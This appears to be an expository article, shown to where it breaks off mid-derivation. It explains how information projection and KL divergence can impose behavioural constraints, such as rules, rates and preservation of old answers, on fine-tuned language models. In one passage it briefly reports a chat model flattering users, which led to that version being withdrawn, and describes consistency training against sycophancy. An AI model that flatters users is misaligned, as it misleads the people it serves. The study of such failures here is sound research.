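# Information projection for imposing behavioural invariants during fine-tuning

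## Fine-tuned models as probability distributions, and what counts as an invariant

An information projection takes a probability distribution and a set of constraints and returns the distribution that satisfies them with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. Applied to language models, it can repair or restrict the effects of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, a coding tool or a customer-service agent. Fine-tuning also changes behaviour in ways its trainers do not want. For example, a shop that trains its assistant to be friendlier may find that it also offers discounts more freely. If the shop can state the behaviour that must be preserved as a constraint, the projection gives a model that satisfies the constraint and otherwise changes as little as possible. The constraint largely determines whether that model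 can be written down, computed and used to generate text.

### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one of them, and the loop continues until it draws a special end-of-text token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the steps:

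$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, then a full stop 0.5, then the end-of-text token 0.9. The probability of the response "Paris." is the product, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. In this sense the model is a distribution over all finite strings, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy.

Anyone with the weights can quickly compute the probability of a given response. Listing all the responses is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ strings of just twenty tokens. The rules people care about mostly concern finished responses, but the network assigns probabilities one token at a time, so a response can look harmless until its last sentence.

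Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from prompts paired with responses that the trainers want. Training adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of each response token, and usually ignores the prompt tokens. The model learns to imitate these responses and generates no text of its own during training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates the useful scale at around a million prompts, with returns diminishing quickly beyond that.

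In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, and training shifts probability toward the ones that score well. The score, or reward, may come from a second network trained on human comparisons, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Trainers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because training on reward alone tends to produce degenerate responses that still score well.

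Both methods adjust weights that all prompts share, so training on one kind of prompt can change behaviour on another. In an extreme example from 2025, which Lambert describes, Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate city streets with absolute directions (north, east) and then tested it with relative ones (left, right). RL raised per-step accuracy with relative directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%, destroying spatial reasoning the model already had.

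Developers now train models in many stages, and some train several specialist models and then distil them into one, so "before fine-tuning" also needs a convention. The reference model, $\pi_0$, is the model just before the stage in question. For an RL stage, this is usually the model produced by SFT.

### KL divergence and its direction

For two policies $q$ and $p$ on the same prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

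This is the average of the log-ratio over responses that $q$ generates. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

Swapping $q$ and $p$ changes the answer. Take an assistant that turns down refund requests 90% of the time and grants them 10% of the time, and a fine-tuned version that does each half the time. With the fine-tuned version in first place, the divergence is

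$$0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

With the original in first place it is

$$0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

If the fine-tuned version never grants a refund, KL(new‖original) is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11 nats, while KL(original‖new) is infinite, because the original sometimes grants refunds and the new version gives them probability zero.

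When the new policy is the first argument of the divergence, removing a behaviour produces a small divergence, and making a rare behaviour common produces a large one. This suits prohibitions, which remove behaviours. However, a small divergence does not guarantee that the model keeps an uncommon but valuable behaviour. Removing a behaviour that made up a tenth of all responses produces a divergence of only about a tenth of a nat.

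The two directions of the divergence are named inconsistently. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) uses both "forward" and "reverse" for the divergence whose first argument is the new distribution and whose second is the pretrained model. It is safer to identify a divergence by the order of its arguments and to keep "forward" and "reverse" for training a network toward a target, where the forward divergence has the target as its first argument and the reverse has the network.

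For whole responses, the sum runs over every possible string, so nobody can compute it exactly for two neural models. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) breaks the divergence between two policies into a sum over positions in the text. Each term is the divergence between their next-token distributions at that position, averaged over prefixes generated by the first policy. Each next-token divergence can be computed exactly, but the average over prefixes requires sampling.

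The divergence is usually estimated by sampling responses from $q$ and averaging their log-ratios. This estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, which the true divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes using the exact next-token divergence along each sampled response instead, and proves that this never increases the variance. Published figures are usually averaged over prompts as well, so a figure can be small even when the distribution changes a lot on a few prompts.

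### Five kinds of invariant

A behavioural invariant is a property of behaviour that must hold, or must stay as it was, whatever else fine-tuning changes. It can be imposed as a constraint or encouraged by penalizing violations. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) drew on their experience with classifiers at Google to argue for constraints, because a constraint has an absolute meaning. A requirement that a classifier catch 80% of the positive cases in India means the same thing however many other constraints there are, whereas the weight on a penalty has meaning only relative to the other weights.

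The simplest invariant is a rule that every response must obey, such as a rule that a bank's assistant never prints a customer's full card number. This is a pointwise constraint, and it can be checked one response at a time. Khalifa and colleagues express such constraints in terms of averages. They define a feature $\phi(y)$ that equals 1 when the response $y$ obeys the rule and 0 when it does not, and require the average of $\phi$ to be 1. Since no response can score above 1, the average can equal 1 only if every response obeys the rule.

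A rate constraint is a requirement on how often something happens. Cotter and colleagues used the term for requirements such as a classifier labelling at least 80% of examples positive. For a text generator, the requirement might be that half of the invented biographies it writes are about women. No single biography can violate this. In RL, a bonus for biographies of women pushes their share toward 100% if there is no divergence penalty. With a penalty, the share can settle at 50%, but only if someone finds exactly the right size for the bonus, which depends on how often the model wrote about women to begin with. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, were therefore a little too strong in concluding that RL cannot express such a requirement because a reward scores one response at a time.

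Often the rate matters only among responses of a certain type. For example, at least 95% of the answers that state a dose of a medicine should also advise checking with a pharmacist. Classifier developers use the same kind of conditional rate to measure recall, or to check that a classifier treats men and women alike. Conditional rates are awkward to constrain because fine-tuning can also change the denominator, which here is the share of answers that state a dose.

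Other invariants relate a model's responses in two contexts. For example, a student who asks whether an essay is good should get the same verdict whether or not she says she wrote it. Such failures are common enough that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained of its flattery. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that pairs a clean prompt with a version containing an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond to the second as it did to the first. Because the training target is the model's own response to the clean prompt, the method only strengthens good behaviour the model already has.

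Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress that inspecting single responses cannot reveal this kind of problem, and they score pairs of responses for agreement. However, a model that outputs "good" half the time and "weak" half the time in both contexts has the same distribution in each, yet verdicts sampled from the two contexts will disagree half the time. Requiring matching samples is therefore a different invariant from requiring equal distributions, because it also penalises randomness.

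The last kind of invariant is preservation, which requires behaviour on chosen inputs to stay as it was before training. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied negative flips, which are questions that an older model answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which matched the answer key, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Across five pairs of successive open-weight models, the older model solved between 43 and 125 of the problems in a small programming test, and the newer one failed between 10 and 17 of those.

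A developer can cap the share of negative flips or require it to be zero. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of limit to a model that is learning to decline unanswerable questions about images, which might also start declining questions it used to get right. Limiting Cotter and colleagues' "churn" is stricter, because churn counts every changed decision, including changes from wrong to right. The choice between the two matters because holding churn at zero also prevents the model from improving on the inputs where churn is measured.

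### Minimal change from what?

Asking for the smallest change that satisfies an invariant presupposes a starting point, and there are two natural ones.

One distribution is the reference model $\pi_0$. The other is the unconstrained optimum $\pi_r$, the policy that training on the task reward with a divergence penalty would ideally reach without the invariant imposed. Korbak and colleagues showed that $\pi_r$ is the reference model with each response's probability scaled according to its reward and then normalized.

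The choice between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_r$ affects what the compliant policy keeps from training. Say a company rewards its assistant for brevity and also requires that it never quote a price. The compliant policy closest to $\pi_0$ is as long-winded as the old assistant, so it loses the brevity that training was meant to produce. The compliant policy closest to $\pi_r$ keeps the brevity, but it also keeps the effects of any mistakes in the reward. If the scoring network favours flattery, for example, that policy will still flatter users wherever the invariant allows it. The two also differ in availability, since anyone with access to the model file can sample from $\pi_0$, while real training runs only approach $\pi_r$. Preservation is a special case, because "as it was" refers to $\pi_0$ even when the developer measures the size of the change from $\pi_r$.

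### A small example, and three levels of closed form

A customer asks a shop's assistant for a discount code. For simplicity, suppose the assistant has only four possible responses, and the shop's rule is that no response may contain a code.

| Response | Content | Probability under $\pi_0$ | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Declines politely and points to the current sale | 0.50 | yes |
| B | Declines in one line | 0.30 | yes |
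| C | Invents a code | 0.15 | no |
| D | Reveals the staff code | 0.05 | no |

The compliance rate, meaning the probability that a response obeys the rule, is 0.80. Many policies would raise it to 1. For example, the assistant could always give response A, always give B, or toss a coin to choose between them. The rule does not determine which of these policies to use, or what should happen to the 0.20 of probability that C and D now hold. If the shop instead set a rate constraint that tolerated a code in 5% of responses, the constraint would not determine how C and D should divide that share.

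Every such question takes a few lines of arithmetic when there are four responses, but when there are $10^{100}$, a correction can have a closed form at one level and not at the next.

The first level is a formula that gives the corrected probability of any response, at least up to a normalizing constant. Khalifa and colleagues give such a formula for both pointwise and rate constraints. It multiplies the pretrained model's probability by a factor that depends only on the constrained features.

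That factor contains a multiplier $\lambda$ for each constraint, which sets how strongly the constraint affects the distribution. The second level is a value for $\lambda$, which the formula leaves unknown. Khalifa and colleagues found their values numerically. They drew a large batch of texts from the pretrained model, reweighted them, and adjusted the multipliers until the squared gap between the actual and desired averages fell below 0.01.

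The third level is a procedure that generates text. "Closed form" is a loose term for this, but it is the level that a user of the model notices. Even when the multipliers are known, the formula can only be used to compare finished responses; it does not give the next-token probabilities needed to write one. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the distribution that the formula defines. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) addresses the same problem without any training. Its ideal policy also has a formula, and the method, Soft Best-of-N, draws several responses from the base model and picks one at random, with weights that favour high reward. The resulting text comes from approximately the right distribution.

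## The information projection and why it has an exponential form

The formula that Khalifa and colleagues applied to language models comes from mid-twentieth-century physics and statistics. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes asked which probabilities to assign to the states of a system when only a few averages, such as its average energy, are known. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) recounts that he treated entropy as a measure of ignorance and chose the distribution with the most entropy among those that match the averages. The statistician Solomon Kullback worked on a more general problem, minimum discrimination information, which minimises the divergence from any chosen starting distribution. If that distribution is uniform over $N$ outcomes, the divergence of $q$ from it is $\ln N$ minus the entropy of $q$, so Jaynes's problem is a special case.

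Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated the problem as geometry and named its solution the I-projection. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of policies that satisfy the constraints, it is

$$p^* = \arg\min_{q \in \mathcal{C}} \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Everything here concerns a single prompt. If a rule must hold on every prompt, each prompt has its own projection. The mathematics is the same if the starting policy is the unconstrained optimum $\pi_r$ instead of $\pi_0$.

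### When there is exactly one closest policy

If $\mathcal{C}$ is convex, meaning that any mixture of compliant policies also complies, then two different compliant policies cannot tie for closest. An equal mixture of the two would also comply, and it would be closer than either because KL divergence is strictly convex in its first argument. Constraints on averages always give convex sets, because the average under a mixture of policies is the same mixture of their individual averages.

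Other constraints can fail this test. For example, a shop that wants to treat all customers alike might require its assistant either to always give a discount code or to never give one. If the starting model gives a code half the time, the nearest policy that always gives one and the nearest that never does are both $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) nats away, so there is no unique projection.

Csiszár proved that a closest policy exists if $\mathcal{C}$ is convex and closed and contains at least one policy at finite divergence from the starting policy. Finite divergence is easy to get with a neural network, which gives every string positive probability. $\mathcal{C}$ is closed if a sequence of compliant policies cannot converge to a non-compliant one, which is true when the features have bounded values, as yes/no features do.

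When a feature is unbounded, as response length is, policies with the same average can converge to a policy with a different average. For example, if a model's responses average 100 tokens and we replace its response with one of $100+n$ tokens with probability $1/n$, the new average is 101 for every $n$. But as $n$ grows, these policies converge to the original model, whose average is 100. A cap on response length prevents this because it leaves only finitely many strings.

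### Where the exponential comes from

Let $\phi(y)$ be a feature of the response, such as the number of discount codes in it, and let the constraint be that its average equals $\mu$. Suppose $q$ is the closest compliant policy, and move a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ from response $y$ to response $y'$. To first order, the divergence changes by

$$\varepsilon\left[\ln\frac{q(y')}{\pi_0(y')} - \ln\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

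If the two responses have the same feature value, the move doesn't change the average. The bracket must then be zero, because otherwise a move in one direction or the other would bring $q$ closer to $\pi_0$. So the projection multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same feature value by the same factor.

Now take three responses with feature values 0, 1 and 2. Removing $2\varepsilon$ from the middle one and giving $\varepsilon$ to each of the others also preserves the average. For this move to leave the divergence unchanged, the logarithm of the middle factor must lie exactly halfway between the other two. The log-factor is therefore a straight line in $\phi$, which makes the factor itself an exponential:

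$$p^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda \phi(y)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda \phi(y)}$$

This is called exponential tilting. The slope $\lambda$ is the multiplier, and $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With several constraints, the exponent is a sum with one such term per constraint.

The argument finds the form but does not prove that the tilted policy is the minimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that needs no calculus. Choose $\lambda$ so that $p^*$ has the required average, and let $q$ be any other policy that has it. Splitting the logarithm at $p^*$ gives

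$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p^*(y)} + \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) + \lambda\mu - \ln Z_\lambda$$

The last two terms are the same for every compliant $q$. Setting $q = p^*$ shows that together they equal $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_0)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Since $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)$ is positive unless $q = p^*$, the tilted policy is the unique minimiser. The equation is called the Pythagorean identity because it resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared length. For a general convex set, such as one defined by "at least" constraints, Csiszár proved the same relation with $\geq$ instead of equality. With finitely many constraints on averages, equality holds whenever the projection exists, but Csiszár also constructed an example with infinitely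 many constraints where it fails.

### Exact formulas for a yes/no rule

Let $\phi(y)$ be 1 if a response obeys the rule and 0 if it does not, and let $s$ be the starting compliance rate. Tilting multiplies the probability of every allowed response by $e^\lambda$ before normalization, so it multiplies the odds of compliance by $e^\lambda$. To reach a compliance rate $m$, the multiplier must equal the difference in log-odds:

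$$\lambda = \ln\frac{m}{1-m} + \ln\frac{1-s}{s}$$

Within the allowed group every response keeps its share, and so does every response within the forbidden group. The divergence therefore depends only on the two totals:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_0) = m\ln\frac{m}{s} + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-s}$$

No finite multiplier gives full compliance, because $e^\lambda$ times any number still leaves the forbidden responses with some share. The projection at $m = 1$ is the limit as $\lambda$ grows, and it has a simple form:

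$$p^*(y) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(y)/s & \text{if } y \text{ obeys the rule}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is the filtered model, the starting policy conditioned on obeying the rule. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves directly that it is the projection. Every response that a fully compliant $q$ can produce has $\pi_0(y) = s\,p^*(y)$, so $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*) - \ln s$. This is smallest when $q$ is the filtered model $p^*$, where it equals $-\ln s$. A Bayesian who learns that an event has occurred updates in the same way, and *The concentration game* (2026) gives the same quantity for that update, the negative log of the event's probability.

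The shop's assistant starts with a compliance rate of $s = 0.80$. Raising this to 95% requires $\lambda = \ln 19 + \ln 0.25 \approx 1.56$, which multiplies the odds of compliance by 4.75.

| Response | Start | 95% compliance | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines and points to the sale | 0.50 | 0.594 | 0.625 |
| B: declines in one line | 0.30 | 0.356 | 0.375 |
| C: invents a code | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0 |
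| D: reveals the staff code | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Cost in nats | 0 | 0.094 | 0.223 |

The rule doesn't fix the ratios of A to B or C to D, and the projection keeps them at 5 to 3 and 3 to 1. The last five percentage points of compliance add more KL divergence (0.129 nats) than the first fifteen. The total is still finite and grows slowly as the starting model's compliance falls. For a model that obeys the rule 1% of the time, full compliance requires only 4.6 nats.

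The multiplier, by contrast, is hard to interpret without $s$. In RL with a bonus of 1 for compliance and a divergence penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal policy is the tilted one with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Dymetman calculates in the paper on binary rewards that reaching 90% compliance requires a $\lambda$ of about 4.4 if the model starts at 10% and 2.2 if it starts at 50%. A model that starts at 90% needs $\lambda = 0$. Dymetman therefore recommends specifying $m$, which requires an estimate of $s$ from a batch of samples. The starting rate also varies across prompts, so the multiplier that takes the shop's assistant from 80% to 95% on one prompt would bring it to only 54% on another where it starts at 20%.

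### What the Pythagorean identity buys

The identity gives the divergence from $\pi_0$ for every other way to comply. An assistant that always gives response A obeys the shop's rule, but its divergence is 0.693 nats. Compliance requires 0.223 of this, and the other 0.470 is unnecessary change. An assistant that chooses A or B with equal probability has a divergence of 0.255 nats, only 0.032 more than the minimum.

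That small excess also limits how much the coin-toss policy can differ from the filtered model. Csiszár uses an inequality which says that the absolute differences in probability between two distributions add up to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which here is 0.254. The actual total is 0.25. A compliant policy whose KL divergence is close to the minimum must therefore be close to the projection.

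A developer can therefore train a policy to match $p^*$ instead of training it to comply while staying as close as possible to $\pi_0$. The two objectives differ by a constant among compliant policies, so they rank those policies identically.

A developer can also add constraints in stages. Suppose the developer projects $\pi_0$ onto the policies that never give a code, and a month later the shop asks that half of the refusals mention the sale. By Csiszár's transitivity theorem, projecting the first result onto the policies that satisfy both requirements gives the same policy as projecting $\pi_0$ onto them directly. The second projection must still impose the old requirement.

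### Features with many values

Suppose the shop cares about the size of the discount. Response C promises 20% off and D reveals a code worth 50%, so the average discount is 5.5%, and the shop wants 2%. With $\phi$ in tens of percentage points and $u = e^\lambda$, the condition on the average becomes

$$0.24\,u^5 + 0.27\,u^2 = 0.16$$

There is no general formula for the roots of a fifth-degree equation, so a computer has to search for the solution, which is $u \approx 0.680$ and $\lambda \approx -0.385$. The projection gives C a probability of 7.9% and D 0.8%, with a KL divergence of 0.055 nats from the original distribution. This time the odds between C and D change, from 3:1 to about 9.5:1, because tilting acts more strongly on the larger discount. A yes/no feature doesn't require a numerical search because $Z_\lambda$ has only two distinct terms, while token count could give it thousands.

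The search is at least an easy one. The right multiplier minimizes

$$F(\lambda) = \ln Z_\lambda - \lambda\mu$$

The slope of $F$ is the feature's average under the tilted policy minus the required average, so it is zero exactly when the constraint holds. The second derivative of $F$ is the feature's variance, which is never negative, so $F$ is convex and any local minimum is also a global one. With one constraint, a program can try a value of $\lambda$, compare the resulting average with the target, and raise or lower $\lambda$ accordingly. With several constraints, it can use gradient descent. For a language model, the averages must be estimated from samples, and noise in the estimates can make the search harder.

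Dymetman proves in the paper on the KL identity that a finite multiplier exists when the target lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of the feature. With several features, the target must lie inside the region that mixtures of their values can reach. A target of exactly 0% off gives the shop the filtered model again. No policy can average 60% off when the largest available discount is 50%.

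Several constraints can also be handled one at a time. Csiszár proved that, over finitely many outcomes, projecting onto each equality constraint in turn and repeating the cycle converges to the projection onto all of them. *An Iterative Procedure for General Probability Measures to Obtain I-Projections* (Bhattacharya, 2006) gives an example showing that this can fail for inequalities. A number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the new distribution must give both the number and its square an average of at least 0.7. A number in that range is never smaller than its square, so the requirement on the square implies the other, and the correct tilt is $e^{3.932x^2}$, with no term for the average of the number itself. Cycling projects onto the redundant requirement first and never undoes that step, ending at $e^{2.672x + 1.943x^2}$. Both distributions meet the requirements, but the second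 departs further from the uniform distribution than necessary. Bhattacharya's algorithm avoids this by removing the factor a constraint contributed earlier before projecting onto that constraint again.

### Is KL divergence the right measure of change?

The exponential form follows from using KL divergence to measure closeness, and a different measure would give a different closest policy. The simplest argument for KL is that it preserves the odds among allowed responses. A rule against codes gives no reason to change the preference between A and B, so the ratio of their probabilities should stay at 5 to 3.

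Minimising squared distance fails this test. It would add the same amount to every allowed response, taking A to 0.60 and B to 0.40. The error is small with four responses, but with $10^{100}$ strings, nearly all of the freed probability would go to gibberish, because nearly all strings are gibberish. Csiszár, in *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*, notes that this method, called Euclidean projection, can also give probability zero to outcomes that the constraints allow.

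However, many measures besides KL preserve the odds, including the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_y (q(y)-\pi_0(y))^2/\pi_0(y)$. It gives the same answers as KL for any yes/no rule, since it too penalizes unequal factors within a group. They differ on the discount example, where the chi-squared projection removes response D and sets C to 10%. So the argument from odds supports the filtered model more strongly than it supports KL. The Pythagorean identity is not unique to KL either, since Csiszár's lecture shows that it holds for a class of measures called Bregman distances, which includes squared distance. KL has both properties, while squared distance does not preserve odds and chi-squared divergence does not satisfy the identity.

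Whether the odds *should* stay fixed is also open to dispute. Philosophers met this question in Jeffrey's rule, which updates beliefs when evidence changes the probability of a class of outcomes without making it certain. *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2021) states that the rule is valid when the relative probabilities within each class stay the same. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) objects to deriving the rule from KL minimization, because the derivation no longer treats this condition as something to check. The statisticians Diaconis and Zabell called the result "mechanical updating". The check matters for the shop's assistant. Customers who used to get a code now get A or B in the old proportions, although A is the better substitute because it points them to a sale. KL divergence doesn't account for how similar responses are, so if the shop wants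 the freed probability to go to A, it has to add a constraint.

A more ambitious defence derives KL from consistency requirements that John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed in 1980 for any method of updating a distribution in response to new information. Korbel (2026) sets them out in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*. The method must give a single answer, and relabelling the outcomes must only relabel that answer. The result must also be the same whether one treats independent groups of outcomes, or independent systems, separately or together. Shore and Johnson concluded that only minimizing KL divergence, or maximizing entropy when the starting distribution is uniform, meets all these requirements.

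KL divergence meets the requirement about independent systems, which chi-squared divergence can violate. Suppose two unrelated customers ask for a code, and the rule requires 95% compliance in each conversation. Under the KL projection the conversations stay independent, so both customers get a code with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chi-squared projection of the pair sets that probability to zero, so a code in one conversation rules out a code in the other, even though the rule doesn't require this link.

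The derivation has gaps. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, conceded that for discrete outcomes it also needs an axiom that information already consistent with the starting distribution should change nothing. That axiom is hard to object to, but the independence axiom has a more serious problem. As Korbel explains, its original wording requires only that each system's distribution come out the same. The chi-squared answer satisfies this, since each conversation still complies 95% of the time. Jos Uffink showed that the axioms, read this way, allow a broad family of entropies, which *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) identifies as having one free parameter. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) attributes the original uniqueness claim to a hidden assumption, and argues that Shannon's entropy is the right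 choice only when the systems really are independent.

Physicists still disagree about whether to add that assumption. Steve Pressé and colleagues defend it, while Constantino Tsallis doubts that it suits strongly correlated systems. Korbel argues that it should not be imposed when only separate constraints are known, because it adds information about the absence of correlations. This objection matters little for separate conversations with a language model, because the software samples them independently and the starting distribution for a pair of conversations already reflects that. The independence requirement gives much less guidance within a single response, where features usually depend on one another.

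The conditional limit theorem gives another reason to use KL. If we draw large batches of responses from $\pi_0$ and keep only the batches that satisfy the constraint as a whole, the distribution of any one response in the kept batches approaches the I-projection as the batch size grows. *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) treats the theorem in general form, and *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states it precisely for suitable convex sets, using a lower bound on an average as its example.

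The reason comes from counting. In Korbel's small example, five throws of a die add up to 19. The results 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 can occur in 120 orders and the results 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 in only five, so the more varied set is 24 times as likely. In general, the probability that $n$ samples from $\pi_0$ look like samples from $q$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_0)}$. For a batch of 1,000 responses from the shop's assistant, the probability of reaching 95% compliance in the proportions of the projection is around $e^{-94}$. The probability of reaching 95% with only A and C is around $e^{-555}$. Both are tiny, but almost every batch that reaches 95% looks like the projection. The divergence has its arguments in this order because it measures how likely samples from the old policy are to look like samples from the new one.

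A language model's answers to separate requests are reasonably described as independent samples, so the theorem's main assumption is sound here. The theorem's relevance to training is less certain, because a trainer is choosing a new policy and has no reason to imitate a run of samples in which the old one happened to comply. The projection reproduces how the old model behaves when it complies, including any undesirable behaviour that accompanies compliance. In the shop example, the curt reply B rises from 30% of responses to 37.5% because it never contained a code.

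None of these arguments makes KL divergence sensitive to harm. At 95% compliance, the projected assistant still reveals the staff code in 1.25% of responses. That could cost the shop a lot of money, whereas an invented code annoys a customer. If the noncompliant 5% consisted entirely of invented codes, the divergence would rise from 0.094 to 0.108 nats, so the two policies are nearly equivalent under KL. The shop can fix this by adding a second constraint that the staff code never appears, which would increase the divergence by only those 0.014 nats.

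## Which invariants can be projected exactly, and their side effects

The shop's rule against discount codes involved one prompt and one yes/no feature. Most invariants that developers want cover many prompts, apply only under some condition, or compare the model's behaviour in different contexts. Several of these still define convex sets, so each has a single closest policy and often a formula for it. But that policy may also introduce changes the developer did not intend.

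### Averages over prompts

Developers usually measure compliance as an average over many prompts. The projection then minimizes average divergence, subject to a requirement on average compliance. The set of distributions that meet this requirement is convex, as with any constraint on an average.

The projection uses the same multiplier $\lambda$ on every prompt. For a yes/no rule, this means the odds of compliance rise by the same factor everywhere. The multiplier on a prompt is the rate at which the divergence grows as compliance on that prompt rises. If $\lambda$ were higher on one prompt than on another, a developer could reduce the divergence without changing average compliance by lowering compliance slightly on the first prompt and raising it on the second, so unequal multipliers can't be optimal.

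Take two equally common prompts, an easy one where the model complies 95% of the time and a hard one where it complies 30% of the time. To reach an average of 90%, the shared factor $u=e^\lambda$ must satisfy

$$\frac{19u}{1+19u}+\frac{3u}{7+3u}=1.8$$

This is a quadratic equation with the positive solution $u\approx 9.66$. The alternative is to require at least 90% on each prompt separately.

| Requirement | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average compliance | Average divergence (nats) |
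|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 0 |
| Average of at least 90% | 99.5% | 80.5% | 90% | 0.290 |
| At least 90% on each | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 0.397 |

The average requirement raises compliance on the easy prompt, which was already good enough, and leaves the hard one at 80.5%. The result also depends on the mix of prompts. If the hard prompt makes up 80% of traffic after release, average compliance drops to 84%, while the model with a separate requirement for each prompt stays above 90%.

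Setting a separate requirement for each prompt also defines a convex set, but each prompt then needs its own multiplier, and calculating it requires the starting compliance rate on that prompt. A developer can estimate this rate for the prompts in a test set but not for every prompt that users will write. Requiring 100% compliance avoids this problem, because an average of 100% requires full compliance on every prompt it covers, and the projection on each of those prompts is then the filtered model.

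Averaging harm scores is riskier when the scores can be negative. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training models to be helpful and harmless, began with a constraint on every response but relaxed it to an average because guaranteeing every response was too hard. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint although one response is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average was already acceptable even though nearly half its responses were unsafe, and training with the average constraint made it no safer.

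One remedy is to replace every negative score with zero before averaging, so that safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The average is then zero only if every response is safe. Averaging the original scores remains common, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents it as the basic formulation. The paper also lists newer alternatives, including a guarantee that holds with high confidence and a constraint on the whole distribution of harm scores.

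A developer can also preserve old behaviour by setting a separate requirement for each prompt. Suppose the old model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of a negative flip, where the old model is right and the new one is wrong. If the new model is correct with probability $m$ and the samples are independent, the chance of a negative flip is $0.9(1-m)$, so $m$ must be at least 94.4%. This minimum is an ordinary rate constraint, although developers often use a KL penalty instead.

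### Conditional rates and Judy Benjamin

Consider an agent that works on a company's servers under the rule "log 95% of the actions you take". A conditional rate is a ratio, which looks non-linear, but multiplying out the denominator gives

$$P(\text{acts and logs}) - 0.95\,P(\text{acts}) = 0$$

This is a constraint on the average of a feature that equals 0.05 for a logged action, −0.95 for an unlogged one and 0 when the agent does nothing. The set is convex and the projection is an exponential tilt, as before.

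The side effect is that the agent acts less often. Let $a$ be the old probability of acting and $b$ the new one, and let the logging rate among actions go from $s$ to $m$. The divergence then has two parts, one for the change in how often the agent acts and one for the change in logging:

$$b\ln\frac{b}{a}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}+b\,k$$

Here $k$ is the cost of correcting the logging rate from $s$ to $m$, given by the usual formula for a yes/no rule. It counts only when the agent acts, so acting less reduces the total. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

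$$\frac{b}{1-b}=\frac{a}{1-a}\,e^{-k}$$

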